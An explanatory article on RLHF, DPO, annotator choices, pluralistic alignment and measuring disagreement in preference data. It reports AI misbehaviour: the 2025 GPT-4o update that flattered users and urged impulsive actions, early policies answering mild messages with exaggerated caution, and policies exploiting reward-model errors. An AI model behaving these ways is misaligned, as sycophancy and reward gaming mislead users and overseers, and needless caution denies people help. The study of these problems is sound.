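# RLHF and preferences fixed before training: what training can and cannot cover

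## How RLHF turns recorded choices into model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Before RLHF, the model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or may continue with more questions of the same kind. RLHF makes the model more likely to give the responses that people choose. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants.

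RLHF depends on choices people made beforehand. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Many thousands of these picks form the preference signal, the record that provides the training target. Developers favour comparisons because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A small group of people makes these choices, and most of the model's later users are not in it.

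### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, an early assistant.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already follows instructions reasonably well. It is the starting point for later training and also the reference policy, the model that later training stays close to. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

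In the second step, the developers fit a reward model: a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Nobody ever supplies that number directly, because the data contain only choices. The link between choices and scores is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

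$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, people should be equally likely to pick either response. They should pick a response with a one-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

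Fitting then becomes a classification problem. Write $y_w$ for the response the judge chose, $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected, and $D$ for the dataset. Training looks for scores that minimise the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the comparison adds about 2.13. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking contractors to rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

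Reward model scores can predict people's choices quite accurately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of RLHF at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the gaps between scores with the choices people made. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted and actual choice rates matched closely. That result covers responses like those in the training data, judged by the same pool of workers.

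The third step trains the policy. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges anything at this stage. InstructGPT's third step used 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

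where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

Developers add the KL penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Bai and colleagues tested this by fitting separate reward models to two halves of their comparison data, then training policies against one and scoring them with the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the independent one did, a sign that the policy was gaining from errors specific to one half of the data. Their KL weight was only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might have been unnecessary in their runs, so developers differ on how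 much the penalty matters.

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt it can be rearranged into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, which is largest when $\pi$ equals

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ a normalising term that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. Reinforcement learning only approximates this solution, but the formula is a good guide to what training does. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its score. The formula also makes the role of $\beta$ easy to work out. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one leads by a single point, the lead that corresponds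 to a 73% preference. With $\beta = 1$, the policy produces them in the ratio 73 to 27. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. An engineering setting that no judge ever sees determines whether a moderate preference in the data remains moderate in the model's behaviour.

In the InstructGPT project, contractors preferred the largest RLHF model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

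### Direct preference optimisation

The third step is cumbersome. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, the PPO version keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates expected reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the closed-form solution above and solves it for the reward:

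$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the logistic loss gives a loss in terms of the policy alone:

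$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, making a larger adjustment when the policy currently ranks the rejected response higher. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that this method matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

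DPO simplifies the computation but still needs human comparisons and makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. It can also make the judgments less directly about the model being trained, since developers like to reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. When that other model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the preferred responses to create a substitute reference policy.

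### What developers settle before training the policy

Before the policy starts to change, developers decide who judges, what the judges look for, what they see and when, and how to combine their answers. In their 2022 projects, OpenAI and Anthropic made these decisions differently, and both described them in unusual detail.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them with a screening test that covered sensitivity to different groups' concerns and agreement with the researchers. Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and at one point roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. It picked its regular workers for the quality of their writing and the variety of their conversations, and did not check whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. Project managers and clients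 also have influence, since they often select the values that annotators then apply, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

Developers pass on their values through the instructions they give to the people who label training data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidance for their contractors and answered questions in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that their own preferences entered the model this way. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore judge the same answer differently at the two stages. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it did not expect much fact-checking,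 and workers often chose responses containing web links that didn't work.

One of Anthropic's instructions for collecting harmlessness data had a large unintended effect. Workers were to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two responses, so that conversations would expose bad behaviour. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies responded to any mildly sensitive message with the same exaggerated caution, recommending therapy to users who had expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to this procedure and advised others to ask workers for the better response instead.

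The prompts and response pairs also limit the record, because a judge can only choose between the responses on the screen. OpenAI's prompts came mainly from customers experimenting with its models on a test page. Most of these customers had come off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The contractors had to guess each customer's intent from the prompt alone. The resulting model, InstructGPT, tended to go along with questions built on a false premise, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few such questions. At Anthropic, every response in the training pairs came from a language model. When researchers wrote a fluent but subtly wrong answer themselves and compared it with an honest admission of ignorance, the reward model gave the wrong answer a much higher score.

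A comparison records what someone preferred on a particular day, judged against the models they were used to. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between some of their models than an earlier experiment had shown. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but also thought that workers' expectations might have risen after weeks of talking to better models.

OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Very little of this disagreement reaches training in a recognisable form. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely show where a second person would have chosen differently. Anthropic's interface let workers indicate how strong a preference was, but the team discarded ties and the weakest preferences and weighted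 the rest equally, regardless of strength. The reward model then assigns one score per response. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amounts to averaging over groups according to their share of the data.

### Repeating the process

Developers can revisit some of these decisions. In iterated RLHF, they have judges compare the newly trained policy's responses, fit a new reward model to the old and new data, and train another policy. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week for about five weeks in the early 2020s. They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where data was scarce, and reasoned that a better policy would supply responses in that range. The rounds added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the roughly 96,000 they already had, but no harmfulness comparisons.

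A controlled comparison tested whether the gain came simply from having more data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model. The other learned from a dataset of the same size, split equally among comparisons from the iterated rounds, the initial model, and an intermediate system that generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Fresh comparisons therefore help more than additional old ones, at least for helpfulness as those workers understood it. The rounds updated the response pairs and the date of the judgements but not the instructions or the method of merging answers, and within each round the policy still trained against a fixed reward model.

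Human comparisons are now one source of feedback among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among its crowdworkers' tasks. It also describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and training data generated by other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data made by vendors and experienced professionals, interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from earlier models. It gives no figure for human comparisons. OpenAI also reports alignment changes to the model, ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning.

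Wang and colleagues describe two alternatives to RLHF. One is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, often by following a written rubric. The other is verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Verifiable rewards avoid the question of whose preferences count, but only for tasks with a checkable answer. The question remains when a model follows a rubric, because somebody has to write the rubric before training begins.

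### Two meanings of "fixed preferences"

Researchers use "preference distribution" to mean two different things, both of which developers fix before or during training. The distinction matters for any claim about how well a model will serve new people.

One is population preferences: how often the people in a population prefer one response to another. Chakraborty and colleagues write this as a weighted sum over groups,

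$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{u} \eta(u)\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

where $p_u$ is the share of group $u$ that prefers $y_1$, and $\eta(u)$ is the probability that a judgement comes from that group. The weights describe who gave feedback, which may not match who uses the model. A group that makes up a third of users and a tenth of judges counts as a tenth.

The other meaning arises with steerable models, which developers train to change their behaviour on request. Here the developers name several objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and usually obtain a separate reward for each. Trade-off weights, written $w$, are non-negative numbers summing to one that say how much each objective counts. A common way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum:

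$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

During training, the developers draw many different values of $w$, so that a single model is trained on many trade-offs. The probability distribution they draw from is the training mix of trade-offs, and it need not match the preferences of any actual population. For convenience, a developer might make every combination equally likely, even if hardly anyone wants a model that optimizes only for brevity.

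The share of people who hold a preference and the weight one person gives it can be similar numbers, but they measure different things. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, every one of them might prefer it only slightly. If one person gives brevity a weight of 0.7, that number describes how they would trade brevity against other qualities and doesn't measure how common such a person is.

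A preference profile describes what a particular user or group wants. It can be a set of trade-off weights, a few example choices or a passage of text. Ouyang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers might condition models on the preferences of particular groups, because no single model could match everyone's preferences at once.

A model can poorly serve an unseen user, someone who contributed no data to training, in two ways. First, the user's choices may differ from those of the people who supplied the comparisons. The rewards are then wrong for that user, and no setting of the weights is sure to correct that. Recruiting more varied judges addresses this problem. Second, the rewards may suit the user well, but the training mix may have hardly covered trade-offs like the one they prefer. Drawing a wider range of weights addresses this problem.

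## Deciding which behaviour should vary between users

Varied judges and a wide range of trade-offs both help a model adapt to its users, but developers first have to decide which parts of its behaviour should adapt. For example, a model should explain aspirin differently to a ten-year-old and a pharmacist, but it should not tell any user that vaccines don't work.

For some behaviours, the decision is easy. Tone, length and level of detail can vary with the user's preferences, because the user is the best judge of whether an answer was too long and loses little if the model guesses wrong. Factual accuracy should stay the same for everyone, because whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on what the person asking would like to hear. Refusal of dangerous requests should stay the same too. Instructions for making a bomb endanger people outside the conversation, so the user's preferences alone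 can't determine whether the model provides them.

Moral advice is harder. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home or to leave her job and look after him. What care costs, how the disease usually progresses and what the law requires of her are questions of fact, but people who know all the facts still disagree about how much she owes her father. A developer could train the model to give everyone the same verdict, to adopt whatever values the user seems to hold, or to set out the main positions and help the user reach their own.

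### The case for a common floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper subtitled *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should fix a non-negotiable floor before they adapt anything. Their floor has four items, each with a check that doesn't rely on approval:

- Competence means solving the user's actual problem. Developers would check business advice by whether the business survives, for example.
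- Factual accuracy means being right about the world, as tests of calibration and forecasting measure it.
- Honesty means not asserting what the model's own internal probabilities mark as false, and not misleading people through omission or false confidence.
- Lawfulness means not helping users to fabricate evidence, pay bribes or evade the courts. It doesn't mean obeying every statute.

When asked in general terms, people say they want an assistant that is accurate and honest. But RLHF learns from their ratings of actual responses, and when rating, they tend to favour the response that agrees with them. On subjects they don't know well, they judge by fluency, confidence and length.

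Kazeev and Phan argue that recruiting more varied judges would not close this gap, because it changes whose preferences the model learns but does not settle whether those preferences are worth reproducing. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. A model matched to population preferences would help with both physical punishment and bribery.

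Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. That is a belief about how things work, and many people who hold it presumably wish things worked differently, so we can infer little from it about what they would want from an assistant.

The proposal has a mathematical side, because a weighted sum of rewards allows any quality to be traded away. Suppose a frank response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for agreeableness, while a flattering one scores 0.3 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy, the frank response wins by 0.62 to 0.54. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.66 to 0.48. Some steerable models even let the user set the weight on harmlessness to zero. Kazeev and Phan borrow their alternative from constrained optimisation. They make competence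 the objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how the model may pursue it. For a steerable model, the same idea would look like this:

$$\max_{y}\; r_w(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(x,y) \ge \tau_j \;\text{ for every constraint } j$$

Here $c_j$ measures how well the response meets constraint $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the minimum. If the minimum for accuracy is 0.8, the model cannot choose the flattering response, whatever weights the user picks. If no helpful response meets every minimum, the model refuses.

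Treating honesty as a constraint also rules out well-meant lies. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade a patient to keep taking it, so a model trained purely on outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good. A model trained under the constraint can choose which facts to emphasise but can't invent any. It can also draft a persuasive sales pitch, but not a fake testimonial.

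Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt a good deal. Language, formality and local conventions should follow the user. Substantive advice should too, as long as no external benchmark shows one side to be right and both sides respect the floor. The care-home question meets both conditions, and they consider advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.

One of the scheme's two weak points is that its minimums are negotiable. Kazeev and Phan concede that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so how strictly developers enforce honesty depends on what the surrounding society tolerates.

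The four items also don't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. If a parent asks for advice on smacking, accuracy requires the model to report the evidence of harm. But a parent who accepts that evidence and still claims a right to smack has made no factual error, and smacking at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Kazeev and Phan plainly don't want the model to endorse it. They also say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark, which by their own criterion could make them a matter for adaptation, yet they count reproducing a population's misogyny as a violation of the floor. To exclude both, they need further commitments, such as protecting children from violence or treating women as equals, which are good but don't come from any benchmark.

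### Who chooses the floor

Pluralists reply that somebody has to choose the minimum standards, and that the choice will reflect that person's culture. They see accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness as a Western, post-Enlightenment selection presented as neutral. Most pluralists still want some limits. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that prominent pluralist proposals already include safety restrictions and exclude hateful responses. The disagreement is about who sets the limits and with what authority.

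Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition. They reply that each item can be judged by something other than popularity, and that accurate information and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. This is a good reason to prefer their list to many others, but someone still has to choose. A calibration test can measure accuracy only after somebody has picked the questions and the pass mark. Someone must also choose which outcomes to pursue, since advice about education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user, so their approach still depends on users' preferences.

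The pluralist reply applies equally to training without a declared floor, since developers already build in values when they choose judges and write their instructions. Kazeev and Phan argue that a model aligned to "aggregate preference" is aligned to whichever preferences developers sampled within their annotation budget. The pluralist point is therefore a stronger argument for openness than against floors. Kazeev and Phan accept much of that argument for openness, and want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators contest it.

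They do not propose a vote on the minimum standards that apply to every user, because majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, finds the same difficulty in law, where societies must give judges the power to decide cases and judges may then use it against the public's wishes.

### How OpenAI divides the decisions

OpenAI sets out which behaviour can vary between users in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. The company also takes public feedback. Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can change it.

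| Level | Examples | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | No help with catastrophic risks or direct physical harm | Nothing |
| User-level defaults | Truthfulness, objectivity | The user can override them, but only with an explicit instruction |
| Guidelines | Tone, style | The user can change them explicitly, or the model can pick up a preference from context |

Developers who build products on the models can also adjust the defaults. The models should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but they should generally make fun of a user who asks them to, despite a default against abuse.

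The middle row differs most from Kazeev and Phan's scheme, which treats accuracy as a constraint no user can lift. OpenAI lets users ask for a different factual stance but wants them to ask openly, so that the model doesn't drift towards it unnoticed. On contested moral questions OpenAI leaves a lot to the user. In its own example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business.

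OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The division between fixed and adjustable behaviour barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

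The revision did give users more influence over style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks the user would like it. The woman with the ill father could therefore ask for advice from within her religious tradition, but the model shouldn't slant its answer based on a guess about her faith.

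That line may be hard to maintain in practice, because under a new subsection the model is also meant to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI classed the retired material as style, including instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he regards as much more than stylistic preferences. Deciding what counts as style is itself a value judgement that somebody at the company has to make.

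Writing down which behaviours should vary between users doesn't guarantee that a model will behave that way. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. In its March account, it gives several reasons, including that no training process can cover every situation and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

### When approval and interests diverge: GPT-4o in April 2025

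An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when immediate approval has too much influence over training. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

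The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic and tried to please users rather than be candid with them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, so adding them as a reward signal probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

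Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI trusted the users' response and launched it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

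A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a response when they read it. Someone who wants to quit a job in anger may be grateful for encouragement that evening but regret the decision a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. User feedback still helped to reveal the problem within days.

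Giving each user a separate model would probably not have prevented this. A model trained on one person's thumbs-up ratings can learn to flatter that person, and researchers have since measured safety losses from personalisation. OpenAI's remedies treated the two kinds of behaviour differently. It promised a choice of default personalities, saying that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, even when user trials look good.

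Serving people's interests is also risky, because a developer or a model may be wrong about what those interests are. The October 2026 Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already changed their mind.

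### A test for sorting behaviours

A developer can sort most behaviours by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Can facts, a calculation or an agreed outcome settle what the right answer is? Keep the answer the same for everyone and adapt only the explanation.
2. Could the behaviour seriously harm someone who hasn't agreed to the risk? Set a limit that no user can change, and publish it.
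3. Is the only evidence of the user's preference a quick rating or a guess about what they want to hear? Keep the default until they ask for something else.

If every answer is "no", the behaviour can follow the user.

A broad request may need to be split into parts first. In the care-home case, the likely course of the father's illness is the same for every user. A limit protects him from being left without care, since he isn't part of the conversation. Within that limit, his daughter decides how much weight to give family duty, and the model should ask her if she hasn't said.

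## Collecting preference data that can show real disagreement

Developers want to find questions like the care-home decision, where informed people disagree and the user should decide, but they can't identify these questions from the usual preference data. An even split between two responses may mean the judges hold firm opposing views, see no difference between the responses, or choose differently from one day to the next.

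### What a forced choice hides

Many preference datasets consist of anonymous forced choices. Each judge has to pick one of two responses, and the record doesn't show who made which pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such data can reveal about a single comparison between responses A and B. They start from each person's leaning: the chance that the person picks A minus the chance that they pick B. Someone who always picks A has a leaning of 1, someone who always picks B has a leaning of −1, and someone who picks each equally often has a leaning of 0. Three quantities then describe the comparison:

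- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average leaning across people.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leaning between people. It measures the disagreement that would remain if the same people answered again, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is how often people would decline to choose if they could. They may find the responses equally good, impossible to compare, or dependent on details the prompt leaves out.

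A forced choice makes people without a preference pick something anyway. Saravanan and colleagues assume that these people flip a fair coin, which is the most favourable case for the data. The share of picks that go to A is then

$$\Pr(\text{A}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. An even split means that μ is 0, and it fits three very different situations:

| What lies behind a 50/50 split | τ | α | What the developer should do |
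|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | Denoise: treat the variation as error and average it out |
| Two equal camps with firm, opposite views | 1 | 0 | Personalise: give each camp the response it prefers |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask: collect more detail before training on the answers |

Lopsided splits are ambiguous too. If 70% of picks go to A, every judge may lean towards A and pick it 70% of the time. It could also be that 70% of judges firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Or 40% may firmly prefer A while the other 60% flip a coin, in which case nobody prefers B.

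More labels of the same kind don't help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two situations produce the same split in anonymous forced choices, any test based on those choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations.

In practice, undecided people may not choose A and B with equal probability. Suppose 20% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the remaining 60% have no preference but pick A because it is longer. A then gets 80% of the votes, although the people with a real preference split evenly. A developer who doesn't know how undecided people choose can't determine even μ from the data.

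### Asking twice and letting people abstain

A developer can separate noise from stable views by showing some people the same comparison again. Count a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1. The chance that two answers differ is half of one minus their expected product. For two strangers, the expected product is μ². For one person who answers twice, it is the average squared leaning, which equals μ² + τ. Writing $D$ for the rate of disagreement gives

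$$D_{\text{strangers}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = 2\,(D_{\text{strangers}} - D_{\text{same person}})$$

If strangers disagree on 50% of labels and people who answer twice contradict themselves on 10%, then τ = 2 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. Two equal camps would produce these numbers if each member picked their camp's response about 95% of the time. If people instead contradicted themselves 50% of the time, τ would be 0 and there would be no camps.

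The formula also holds for averages over many comparisons, and applying it to InstructGPT shows how little can be learned from an agreement rate alone. OpenAI's contractors disagreed on about 27% of labels. If they had contradicted themselves on 5% of repeats, the average τ would be 0.44, and a single reward model would override many stable preferences. At 25%, the average τ would be only 0.04, and nearly all the disagreement would be noise.

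Repeating a question to the same person can't separate noise from indifference, because someone who flips a coin contradicts themselves half the time in either case. A "no preference" button measures α directly, and μ is then the share who pick A minus the share who pick B. But the button can't show whether people hold firm, opposite preferences, since an even split with no abstentions could come from two such groups or from pure noise. A developer therefore needs to both repeat questions and allow abstentions.

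Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule. The rule is to ask for more information if α is above a chosen threshold, personalise if α is low and τ is high, and denoise if both are low. They check α first because it would be rash to average or personalise answers that many people didn't want to give.

They tested the rule on 360 simulated comparisons, 120 for each of the three situations. Each comparison had 512 anonymous forced choices, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and as many answers that allowed abstention as repeat pairs. With forced choices alone, the rule did little better than chance. Adding only repeats let it identify the comparisons that called for personalisation, and adding only abstentions let it identify those that called for a question. It reliably identified all three situations only when it had both.

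Saravanan and colleagues generated all of this data from the constructions in their own proofs and fitted no reward model, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how real judges behave. Their formula requires about 20,000 repeat pairs per comparison to guarantee a 95% chance of classifying all 360 comparisons correctly, although the simulation did well with far fewer. Developers can more realistically collect repeats on a small sample and estimate the average τ for a topic or a type of prompt.

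### Repeats with real people

The formula for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their leaning. But people remember what they picked and may repeat it to be consistent. Suppose judges would contradict themselves on 30% of repeated questions if they had forgotten their first answers, but memory lowers that to 15%. If two different judges disagree half the time, the estimate of τ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and some noise is mistaken for stable preference. A long gap between the two answers can make the estimate too low instead, because some people will have really changed their minds.

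Researchers can reduce the effect of memory on repeat ratings by waiting and by changing how the comparison looks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. However, similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

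*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own preference judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer drawing on personal memories and the other not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

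Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is far from the 10% self-contradiction in the worked example. If the other 32% were all reversals, τ could not exceed 0.36 for such comparisons, even if strangers split evenly. Because of this instability, the researchers trained and tested only on clear preferences, which left 291 of their 821 usable judgements. Another 148 of the 821 (18%) were ties, which a forced choice would have turned into preferences.

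A high τ can come from opposing values or from a lasting difference in how two judges read the instructions. Both are hidden context, meaning anything that affected a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. A developer should personalise for a difference in values but rewrite the instructions to remove a misunderstanding. Because a high τ is consistent with either cause, the developer has to ask judges for their reasons.

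### Finding out who disagrees

Repeated judgments can show that stable groups exist without showing how large they are or what each one prefers. Suppose 62% of all picks go to A. A group with 70% of the judges might pick A 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it 20% of the time. Two groups of equal size that pick A 94% and 30% of the time would also give 62% overall.

The ICML position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that this ambiguity remains however much pooled data a developer collects. It simulates two groups with opposite preferences over five attributes of a response. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any of the attributes. Its average squared error was 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within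 the groups, about eight times larger, so a developer who checked only the overall fit would miss the failure. In a further test, the ratio between these errors grew from about 1 to more than 4 as the groups' preferences diverged.

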